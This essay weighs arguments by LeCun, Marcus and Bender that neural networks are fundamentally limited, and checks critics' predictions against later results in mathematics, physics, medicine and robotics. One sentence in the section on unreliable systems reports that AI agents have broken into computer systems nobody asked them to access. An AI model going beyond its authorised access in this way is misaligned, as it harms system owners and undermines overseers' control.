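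A 10% estimate was less unusual than the reaction to it suggests. In October 2023, between 38% and 51% of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey, depending on the question, already put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10% or more. Most of them were answering without a time limit, and the rest about the next 100 years. Hubinger put the chance above 10% for the next ten years alone. The September warnings differ from the surveys in covering a shorter period, and no published survey that asks AI researchers about extinction has yet asked about the next ten years.

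## The arguments that neural networks are fundamentally limited

The researchers who told pollsters that scaling was unlikely to produce AGI did not have to give reasons. The best-known critics of neural networks have explained theirs at length, and some of those reasons would overturn much more of the field than others. Four of their claims, from the narrowest to the most sweeping, are:

1. Language models alone will not reach AGI (Yann LeCun).
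2. Neural networks need a symbolic partner, meaning a component that works by explicit rules or logic (Gary Marcus).
3. No network trained only on text can understand language (Emily Bender).
4. The whole AI enterprise is a confidence trick (Bender and Alex Hanna).

Marcus's claim implies LeCun's, because a system that needs a symbolic partner to reach AGI is not a language model alone. LeCun's claim is therefore at least as probable as Marcus's. Bender's claims don't imply the others, since someone could think that language models will never understand anything and will still do the full range of intellectual work. To place her claims, we need the four questions that help to tell a narrow departure from a sweeping one.

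### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass human intelligence in every domain. He objects to one kind of network, the language model. In talks in 2025 and 2026, including *World Models* (2026) at ETH Zurich, he said that language models are useful for writing code and finding information but cannot predict the consequences of their actions.

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) compares how much data a large language model and a small child learn from. He calculates that the model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and two million optic nerve fibers each carry about 10 bytes a second, so the child has received 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or about 50 times as much. LeCun concludes that text contains only a small part of what people know. He wants networks that learn from video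 how the world behaves, predict the results of each possible action, and choose actions that reach a goal.

But bytes are a poor measure of information, since neighboring nerve fibers carry nearly the same signal from one moment to the next. People born blind get none of those bytes and are no less intelligent. The philosopher David Chalmers (2023), in *Do Language Models Require Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, compared models trained on text alone with models that also process images. On text-only tasks, the models that also process images sometimes did slightly better and sometimes no better.

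LeCun's most famous argument is about errors that accumulate. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose each word has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n words is still correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A model that gets 99 words out of 100 right would write a correct thousand-word answer about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concluded on his slide that such models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the argument at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land, a news site about online marketing.

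The algebra is correct, but it describes a language model only under certain assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the probability of an error is the same at every step, the errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun knows that the second is doubtful. He called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recalls in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

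Dropping the assumption that errors are independent greatly changes the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes no errors on the easier half of questions and gets 2% of words wrong on the harder half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but the chance of a correct thousand-word answer is now about 50%, because all the errors are in answers to the harder half.

Repair matters just as much. Let the model go off track with probability e at each word, and let it get back on track with probability r at each word while it is off. In the long run it must leave the track as often as it returns. If s is the share of the time it spends on track, then

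s × e = (1 − s) × r, so s = r / (r + e)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, s is 0.1/0.11, or about 91%. The model gets close to this level within a few dozen words and stays there however long the answer is. LeCun's formula is the special case where r = 0.

| Chance of repair at each word | Chance of being on track at word 1,000 (e = 0.01) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
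| 0.5 | 98% |

A model can repair an error by noticing a contradiction in its own working and starting that part again. In Miranda's example, a program that checks mathematical proofs rejects an invalid step, and the model goes back and tries another. Miranda proposes measuring how success falls with length to determine whether real systems follow LeCun's formula or the formula with repair.

The reply doesn't eliminate the problem. A model that is on track 91% of the time still gets about one in eleven answers wrong, and reaching 99% would require repairs to be 99 times as likely as errors. Some errors also can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file. An agent with a 1 in 100,000 chance of making such an error at each step has about a 37% chance of avoiding one for 100,000 steps, as LeCun's formula predicts. The argument is therefore strongest for agents that work for a long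 time without supervision. It would be equally strong for a person in the same job, since nothing in the formula is specific to neural networks.

LeCun also objects that a language model does the same amount of computation for each word, whether the question is easy or hard. This is a handicap for a model that has to answer immediately, but one that can write out its working first can use more words, and so more computation, on harder questions.

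The Decoder reports a debate in which Adam Brown of Google DeepMind defended the opposite view. Brown compared predicting the next word to biological evolution, where a simple rule applied on a huge scale produces complicated results. He cited models that solved Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and said he saw no sign of progress levelling off.

LeCun's conclusion departs only narrowly from the field's views, if at all. He could be right even if every established finding, including the scaling law, is true. Most members in the AAAI poll shared his doubt, so his view was not contrarian at the time. He also doesn't need to think his opponents are incompetent. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

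Every practitioner knows that multiplying many numbers below one gives a small number, so the formula could prove LeCun's conclusion only if most of the field had missed a point from a first course in probability. The conclusion may well be true, but the formula isn't a good reason to believe it.

### Marcus and the case for symbols

Marcus thinks that neural networks go by resemblance to their training examples, whereas a pocket calculator follows a procedure that works for all numbers, so it multiplies a new pair as reliably as any other. In *Math is hard* (2023), he cited a network of two billion weights trained on 50 million arithmetic problems. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, against about 5% for ChatGPT, but its accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer. Marcus argued that a system that had learned what multiplication is would get them all right. He concluded that "LLMs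 on their own remain stuck", though a hybrid might work.

Most people would also fail to multiply five-digit numbers in their heads, but that doesn't show that they don't know the rule. They do much better with pencil and paper. If a network's accuracy also jumps when it can write down intermediate steps, its errors may come from a lack of working memory rather than from not having learned the rule.

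That defense comes from the best-known case against neural networks as models of the mind, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, published in 1988 by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They cited what people can do with pencil and paper as evidence that people know more grammar than they can apply in their heads. Their main argument begins with the fact that no native speaker can say in English that John loves the girl without also being able to say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

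Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property of real speakers systematicity. It is easy to explain if sentences have parts that keep their meanings when they change places. They argued that thoughts are systematic too, since anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They concluded that thoughts must have parts and that the mind must have rules for combining them.

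In the networks of the 1980s, a unit or a pattern of units could stand for the whole thought that John loves the girl, but this didn't guarantee that the network could also represent the girl loving John. An engineer could even build a network that inferred "John went to the store" from a sentence saying that John and one or three other people went, but not from one saying that John and two others went. Since no human mind has gaps like these, Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a neural network at the level of thoughts. They allowed that the brain might be a network that carries out a symbolic program, as a computer's circuits do.

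Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument is about what explains a mind and sets no limit on what a network can do. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) stress this in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, though they defend the challenge. They imagine a language with four sentences, which say that a is related to a, a to b, b to a, and b to b. A list of the four sentences would let a machine use the language perfectly, but it would not explain why every speaker knows all four instead of only some. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) likewise treats systematicity, as Fodor and Pylyshyn meant it, as a property of mental representations, not of behavior.

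A skeptic who wants to use the argument to predict failure therefore needs the further claim that a network won't reliably learn in training what its design doesn't guarantee. Cognitive scientists disagree about this. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, think that large models have largely met the old criticism. They point out that about 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. They admit that misspellings or capital letters can still change a model's behavior in odd ways, and that models need trillions of words where a child needs 10 million to 100 million. But they add that people don't follow rules perfectly either, and they judge the remaining gap to be "smaller than ever before".

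Goodale and Mascarenhas tested one of the main pieces of evidence that neural networks can generalize systematically, a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni described in *Nature* in 2023. Lake and Baroni trained it on many miniature languages in which made-up words stand for colored discs. If "fep" means a red disc and "fep blicket" means three red discs, "kiki blicket" should mean three discs of whatever color "kiki" is. They claimed that after this training the network generalized as people do. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that it struggled with rules even slightly outside the range it had practiced on, and was unsystematic on many problems within that range. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also argues that networks still lack human-like systematicity.

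The test shows that Lake and Baroni claimed too much for their network. It tells us less about the largest models, which have many more weights and far more varied training. But those models may be fluent partly because their training data included something similar to almost everything people ask. Systematic tests on invented languages are a good way to find out, because the languages are new to the models.

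Marcus has since argued that the industry is coming around to his view. After the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software, leaked in 2026, he examined it in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. He found a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points that matches patterns using ordinary if-then rules. He took this as vindication, because Anthropic had not trusted the language model to do the job alone. He also counts any system that writes and runs code as a hybrid, because the code is symbolic.

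This makes Marcus's claim easier to defend but much less controversial. Practitioners who connect a language model to a calculator, a search engine or a proof checker already accept that networks benefit from symbolic tools. Nearly all software contains if-then rules, so by this standard nearly every commercial system would count as a hybrid. His more disputed claim is that Claude Code is better because of its symbolic parts and not because of scaling. Someone could test this by keeping the rules and substituting a weaker language model, then keeping the original model and removing the rules.

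Marcus has also stated the claim with different degrees of confidence. In 2023 he said that language models alone remained stuck. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls hybrids the most promising path, and in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* Marcus calls them "a stronger starting point". A researcher who disagrees with the 2023 statement might still accept that hybrids are a stronger starting point. François Chollet, who created the widely used deep learning software Keras, takes a similar position. His new company, Ndea, tries to combine the intuition of language models with a search through possible programs, according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

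In its strong form, Marcus's view is that no network can learn a general rule by itself. This departs further from the field than LeCun's view does, because everyone who expects trained networks to learn such rules would have to be wrong. A single clear counterexample would refute it. But Marcus attributes one specific mistake to his opponents, not general incompetence, and both sides can run the tests. The evidence from invented languages is the kind that someone who disagrees with a field on one specific point should be able to produce.

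### The octopus and the bear

Bender's claim about understanding comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper she wrote with the computational linguist Alexander Koller. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, from its meaning, which links the form to something outside language. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs that each match an expression with an intent a speaker can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from it to the intent. They argue that a system given only expressions has nothing from which to learn the intents.

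In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He has never seen the islands and knows no English, but he is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day he cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

O does well as long as A is only chatting. When she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, he doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so he replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to reply to similar messages. A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. O cannot help, and A would discover the deception if she survived. GPT-2 answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller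 asked it a similar question.

They add two simpler cases. A model trained on all the Java programs on a large website, but never shown what any program does, would have no way to learn how to run one. A model trained on English text and, separately, on photographs without captions could not say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They say the tests are unfair because the training data doesn't contain what the model needs, and that this is their point. Children don't learn language from form alone either. Dutch children who choose to watch German television, for example, don't pick up German from it.

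The argument is narrower than people often assume. Bender and Koller explicitly exclude systems that train on something besides form, such as text paired with images or examples labeled by people. They also concede that real collections of Java code contain unit tests, small programs that record which output a given input should produce, and that a learner able to interpret them would have some access to meaning. Many current systems learn from images, human ratings and the results of running code, so the argument doesn't show that they can't understand.

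The premise that form contains no clue to meaning is open to doubt even for pure text. Bender and Koller mention programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate collections of text, without a dictionary or paired sentences. Such programs can work because words are related to one another in similar ways in different languages, as the words for "dog", "bark" and "cat" are. A program might similarly be able to match the patterns in a language with those in a large collection of photographs. O would still need some contact with the islands to connect the language to them, but perhaps very little.

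Chalmers accepts part of the argument. He thinks a system without senses could not fully understand redness or how to ride a bicycle, but he sees no reason why it could not think about mathematics, itself, or hypotheses about the outside world. He cites the medieval philosopher Avicenna, who held that a man created in mid-air, unable to see or feel anything, would still know that he exists.

Researchers in Bender's own field are divided over her claim that no amount of text could ever be enough for a model to understand language. In a 2022 survey, people who study language processing split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Bender and Koller also had evidence from other researchers that the field had misjudged its systems. BERT, a language model from Google, had done surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments.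 When researchers added examples in which they had negated one part of the argument, BERT's score fell to the level of chance, because it had relied on words that hinted at the right answer. But this was evidence about BERT, and much more is needed to show that no amount of text could ever be enough.

### What a claim about understanding rules out

A critic who says that a network doesn't understand may be making a claim about its abilities, its inner workings, or whether it has subjective experience. Only the first two conflict with what practitioners find in their experiments. We can tell which claim the critic is making by asking what would show it to be false.

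In 2020 Bender and Koller wrote that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and they described one in which the system is asked how to use sticks to fend off a bear. Anyone who thinks a text-trained model could give useful advice in that situation disagrees with them about a fact, and can settle the question by asking a model.

They also wrote that it would seem to contradict their conclusion if translation programs that learn without paired sentences became as accurate as programs that learn with them. But they then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding after all. That may be true, but if a critic responds this way to every success, no behavior could count as evidence against the claim.

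In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, which Bender and Koller discuss, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules in a library of books. Searle stipulates from the start that the answers are perfect and maintains that nobody in the room understands them, so no test of the answers could count against his view.

Chalmers proposes two words for understanding. To b-understand is to behave as if one understands, and to e-understand is to have the experience of understanding. He thinks current language models may b-understand without e-understanding, and that any further question of whether they *really* understand is "a verbal question".

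If Bender meant only that language models don't e-understand, she would not be contradicting practitioners. The answer to the first of the four questions, how many accepted findings must be false, would be zero, because no result about training, scaling or test scores measures experience. The relevant experts would be philosophers and scientists who study consciousness, and practitioners who disagreed with her would have no special authority.

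But if the claim is compatible with any behavior, the critic can't use it to show that AI will fail at nursing, is a bad investment or is harmless. A program can steal a password without knowing what a password is, for example. Critics go wrong when they defend the claim in this weak sense and then draw conclusions that follow only if it rules out many behaviors.

A claim about inner workings falls between the two. Someone who says that a model relies on telltale words and has no representation of what a sentence is about predicts that the model will fail when those words change and the meaning stays the same, though they don't rule out any single answer. BERT failed in that way. Griffiths and colleagues recommend testing for such failures and using tools that examine and alter a network's internal activity. On this reading, practitioners who say that a model understands would have misdescribed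 their own system, and an experiment could show it.

Many disputes about the word are milder. Bender and Koller objected when researchers wrote that models "comprehend" text after measuring only test scores, and asked them to drop such words or define them as technical terms. A practitioner can agree to this without withdrawing any results.

### *The AI Con*

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute who used to work at Google, extend the criticism from language models to the whole industry. They treat "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term for a loose collection of technologies, and describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text. They argue that the hype helps companies replace workers and public services with something worse. They see predictions of doom as part of the same hype, because people who promote AI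 and people who fear it both assume that the machines are becoming enormously powerful.

Some of these criticisms concern only particular products. For example, software sold to predict which job applicants will succeed may not work, as Kapoor and Narayanan also argue. A buyer can check this by comparing the predictions with what happened.

The charge in the title is far broader. A confidence trick sells the victim something that isn't there, so if the whole enterprise were one, the people who report what networks can do must be lying or fooling themselves, and so must the outsiders who test the systems. Judged by all four questions, this would be a sweeping departure. Many findings, made by many people on many tasks, would have to be false, and those people would have to be incompetent or dishonest about their own subject. There is some independent support for the explanation that AI companies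 profit from exaggeration, but it doesn't apply to everyone who has checked.

Some of the checks don't depend on trusting a company. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open model such as Meta's Llama and test it on their own problems. A program that checks proofs line by line accepts or rejects them regardless of who wrote them. Even Marcus, who has spent decades criticizing neural networks, called it "truly, genuinely amazing" when the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's Claude in November 2026. Marcus accepts that the ability is real but disputes how much it shows about AI. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he insisted that Alpöge had guided the work for months, that AI could not have done it alone, and that AGI had not arrived.

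"Con" could also refer only to the finances. Investors may have paid far too much for companies that will never earn it back, and executives may have encouraged them. That would be a serious accusation, but one for economists and accountants to judge, and we would learn little from it about neural networks. Many investors in nineteenth-century railways lost their money even though the trains worked.

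## How the predictions of limits have fared

A claim that neural networks will never do something has no deadline, so critics can keep making it. But some critics have named a task or a date, and anyone can now compare their predictions with what happened.

### The wall and the wager

In March 2022 Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay in the magazine Nautilus, that scaling had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and that the field might already be near a point of diminishing returns. He recommended combining neural networks with symbolic systems. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, an essay in the magazine Noema, he again urged researchers to reconsider their concentration on deep learning.

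The Nautilus essay gave no date and no measure of progress, so whether it was right depends on how one reads its title. As a prediction about deep learning in general, it failed. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later and the much more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, and reasoning, one of the abilities Marcus had listed, improved greatly. The essay did better as a prediction about scaling alone, because much of the later progress came from training language models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and from letting them work at length before answering. But these additions were mostly further training of neural networks, which isn't the remedy Marcus had in mind. He was largely right about truthfulness, since models still state falsehoods with confidence.

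Later in 2022 Marcus committed himself to proper terms. Elon Musk had said he would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029, and Marcus offered him a bet of $100,000. He predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to:

1. watch a film and say accurately what is going on in it
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
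4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by working with a non-expert
5. convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win the bet if AI managed at least three of the items on the list. He never took it, but the list is still a good test, with about three years left.

The fifth prediction has probably failed already, unless "arbitrary" means any proof at all. In 2026 AI systems translated long and difficult arguments into code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. One proof runs to 17 million lines, 1,700 times the length Marcus named in his fourth item. But an expert mathematician directed that work, and Lean automatically rejects faulty proofs, while most software has no check that catches every bug. For the first two items, Marcus gave no threshold for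 "accurately" and "reliably". A lenient judge could say AI has met three of the five today, while a strict one might count only the last. Marcus's prediction about cooking is his safest, given how often robots still fail at simpler jobs.

### Multiplication

Marcus claimed in the subtitle of an October 2023 post about arithmetic that language models don't truly understand multiplication "no matter how much data you train them on". He pointed out that his pocket calculator, with no training at all, would score 100%.

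Seven months later, Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber (2024) described a better way to train language models in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. They taught the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about a sixteenth as many weights as the network Marcus had discussed, to write out every intermediate step of a multiplication, then gradually removed the steps as training continued. The model could then multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. With standard training, it could not multiply numbers longer than four digits.

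So the training method caused much of the failure. But the network still reached only 99%, not 100%, on numbers of the length Deng and colleagues had trained it on. The experiment doesn't refute Marcus's narrow claim that a network by itself doesn't acquire the rule in the way a calculator has it.

He concluded from the errors that language models on their own were stuck, and that conclusion has fared much worse. He also cited a collection of other mathematical mistakes that the mathematician Daniel Litt had been posting. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) recalled that three years earlier AI systems could not reliably add two numbers, and wrote that they were now "autonomously resolving major open questions". Skill at long multiplication turned out to be a poor guide to skill at proving theorems, as it is in people.

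### Chollet's puzzles

In 2019 François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He designed its puzzles to resist the main advantage of language models, having seen so much text. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid. Because every puzzle has its own rule, memorizing old ones helps very little.

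For five years Chollet seemed to have found a real limit. GPT-3 scored 0% on his test in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far larger investment, scored about 5% in 2024. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length, scored 75.7% within the contest's spending limit and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. Chollet called this a surprising and important jump and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". He also correctly predicted that o3 would score under 30% on the next version of the test, where it scored about 3%.

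The second version came out in March 2025 and lasted eleven months, until Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85% on it in February 2026. The first version had lasted five years. The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. The leading models scored under 1% on it at first, but a benchmark's scores at release are a poor guide to its scores a year later.

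Chollet correctly predicted that enlarging the models of 2020 would not solve his puzzles and that o3 would struggle with new ones. People who took the puzzles as evidence that neural networks could never solve such problems were wrong about both sets.

### The mathematics of 2026

Skeptics used to draw their favorite examples from mathematics. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede report that AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, and that in September OpenAI released a proof resolving the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

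On October 6 OpenAI published 372 more results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the release and its terms. OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of the computing that a paying ChatGPT user gets, which the paper very roughly estimates at $100 to $1,000. The company had posed about 4,000 problems, so it got results on 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. Those success rates are low, but people had already tried and failed to solve every one of these problems.

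On November 20 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on a single line, and the conjecture had become the most famous open problem in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that at dinner the evening before, someone had asked him whether it would take AI several more years, and he had said not to be sure of such things anymore. AI had already proved that the zeros lie at most 3/8 away from the line. (Aaronson, a computer scientist, meant his title as a joke about Bender's phrase. Many readers scolded him for insulting the models.)

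Alpöge published only Lean code, so the question was whether to trust the code. As Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted the four questions to ask about any such proof eight days earlier. Volunteers answered all four within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

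1. Is the formal statement the right one? It comes from mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same output.
3. Does it prove that statement and not a similar one? Two independent tools compared the two and found them identical.
4. Is the proof itself valid? Lean's official checker accepted it, and so did several others that different people had written in different programming languages.

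Nobody had to trust Anthropic, which employs Alpöge, to get this answer. Practitioners can rarely offer a skeptic evidence of that quality.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, so its results don't depend on companies' choice of problems, which a skeptic might suspect favors AI. Of the hundred most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the preceding six months, either by AI or by people, most of whom relied heavily on it. That is more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025, when the record for a single year was four. djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at searching for counterexamples, which can be easier than proving that something always holds. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

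The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised forecasters as well as skeptics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the community estimate for a proof on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s in July. He adds that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

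### Guidance, Lean and Deep Blue

Marcus responded to both events within days. On October 7 he complained mostly about secrecy, writing that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure, its training data or its failure rate, and that outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had written each proof in one attempt or had gone back and forth with Lean. He was right that a scientific journal would not have accepted this secrecy. Three days later Leech and colleagues supplied a failure rate, but they found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts OpenAI had used.

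After the Riemann proof he made four separate arguments, which need separate answers.

Marcus's first point was that AI had needed Alpöge, whom he called "a brilliant mathematician with brilliant instincts". Alpöge's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, partly supports this. Alpöge chose the approach of combining two ideas that worked in a much simpler setting, and he steered Claude to the place where a similar combination might work. But he also wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The argument needed a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over prime powers up to X. Alpöge expected that detail alone to astonish mathematicians.

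Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he has a motive to praise it, but he has an even stronger motive to claim credit for himself, and he gave much of it away. Expert guidance can't explain the October results. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that nearly all of them came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt. The need for an expert therefore depends on how hard the problem is. Whether AI needed one for the Riemann hypothesis will become clearer if a later model tries to find a proof unaided.

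Marcus's second argument was that Lean is a symbolic system, and that mathlib holds over two million lines written by hundreds or thousands of people over several years. Both points are true, and he had said in the 2023 post that a hybrid might well work. But Lean checks proofs, and someone or something else has to come up with them. Only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof, so for the other 58% the company relied at least partly on written arguments. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew three results and repaired 14, which they consider normal for research at this level. The Riemann proof is also about eight times as long as mathlib. Lean probably mattered a lot in training and in catching errors, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not published enough for anyone to say how much.

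The third argument was that the result isn't very useful or innovative. Marcus mentioned the proof's length of 250,000 pages and said nobody had yet drawn general lessons from it. Alpöge admitted the next day that the page count was a joke (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The real figure is about 60,000, which is still far too long for anybody to read. That nobody had drawn general lessons two days after the release shows very little. Aaronson (2026, *The Mathocalypse*) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results either, but thought that anyone who harps on this misunderstands how mathematics ends up helping the rest of science.

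The fourth was that success in mathematics may not carry over, because in most fields no program can verify an answer. Marcus compared the proof to the 1997 defeat of world chess champion Garry Kasparov by IBM's computer Deep Blue, an astonishing use of brute force that didn't generalize to much else. He said people had wrongly written that Deep Blue's win would change the world.

Deep Blue is a good comparison in that a machine can check exactly whether it has succeeded at chess or formal proof, so it can practice without a teacher. But engineers built Deep Blue's chips and its rules for judging positions specifically for chess, and it could do nothing else. Claude is a general language model that people also use for writing software and answering letters, so the comparison fails there. One can investigate whether Claude's mathematical ability came with other abilities.

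### Physics, medicine and robots

Three tests from autumn 2026 bear on transfer. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI had its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians work through simulated patient cases by asking questions and ordering tests. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid.

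| Test | Best AI result | People | What decides whether an answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 calculations in theoretical physics | 49 correct | A world expert would typically need up to about a day for each | The experts' own solutions |
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% correct | 36%, with reference materials | The known diagnosis |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% correct | 47% | The known diagnosis |
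| Ten tasks with a simulated humanoid | 61 of 100 attempts | No comparison | Whether the robot completes the task |

The physics result is the hardest for Marcus to explain. Theoretical physics has no library on the scale of mathlib and no program that rejects wrong steps as Lean does. Even the experts had trouble checking the answers. Several they first marked wrong turned out to be right, and the model had found errors in their solutions. The calculations do resemble mathematics, though, so the step from proofs to physics is small.

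In medicine, nobody can prove a diagnosis, and doctors have to choose their next question with incomplete information. The simulated patients made this easier because they answered in writing and never withheld a symptom out of embarrassment. The result shows that the system reasons well about cases, but it is weaker evidence of how the system would do on a hospital ward.

All these tests have checkable answers, though. They refute the view that AI succeeds only where a program can verify every step, but not the view, closer to Marcus's, that it succeeds mainly where there is a right answer for somebody to verify. His examples of the other kind of work, borrowed from the journalist Jeremy Kahn, were negotiating a contract and preparing a corporate tax return. Although a tax return has mostly right answers, a contract negotiation has none, so a fair test would need experienced negotiators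 to judge the results without knowing which came from a machine.

The robot test suggests that a clear standard of success isn't enough either. Anyone can see whether a humanoid has done its job, yet the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, failed 39 times in 100. Machines have difficulty with steps that people find trivial, such as keeping their balance while reaching for something, and a model trained mostly on text has had little practice at them. LeCun's complaint about language models fits this result better than Marcus's does.

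Marcus deserves credit for predicting in 2024 that verifiable methods would help more in mathematics than in other fields. Mathematics has had about a third of its most-discussed problems solved in half a year, and no other field has seen comparable progress.

### Unreliable systems

The prediction skeptics have repeated longest, that neural networks would keep making mistakes a competent person wouldn't make, has held up best. The diagnostic system MAI-DxO missed one in six of the hardest cases, and AI agents have broken into computer systems that nobody asked them to access.

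Mowshowitz relays an exchange in which a user asked Claude how likely it was that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window. Claude answered 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Anthropic's own models had found a proof. When Claude learned of it, it said its biggest mistake was not considering that the question might be a sign that a proof already existed.

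Good results on part of a job also don't mean a machine can do the whole job. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) says that current AI does in minutes things that used to take hours, but estimates that it speeds up doing mathematics by only about 50%, because the work also includes having ideas, organizing them and understanding them. Dynomight compares this to a trip from London to Rome, which would still include getting to the airport even if planes flew ten times as fast.

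But persistent errors are weak evidence for a fundamental limit. People also make errors all their lives, and an unreliable system can still prove theorems that no human had proved. Unreliability counts most against leaving AI unsupervised with important tasks.

### Practitioners' forecasts

Some practitioners have failed badly by the same rule. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down yet. He said people should stop training radiologists now, because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

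Hinton's five years ended in 2021 and his ten in the autumn of 2026, and hospitals still employ radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more of them in 2025 than when Hinton spoke, according to Steve Lohr's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025) in The New York Times. Networks read some kinds of scans as well as specialists do, but radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the result. If medical schools had taken Hinton's advice, hospitals would now be very short of radiologists. Marcus was right to open his Nautilus essay with this forecast.

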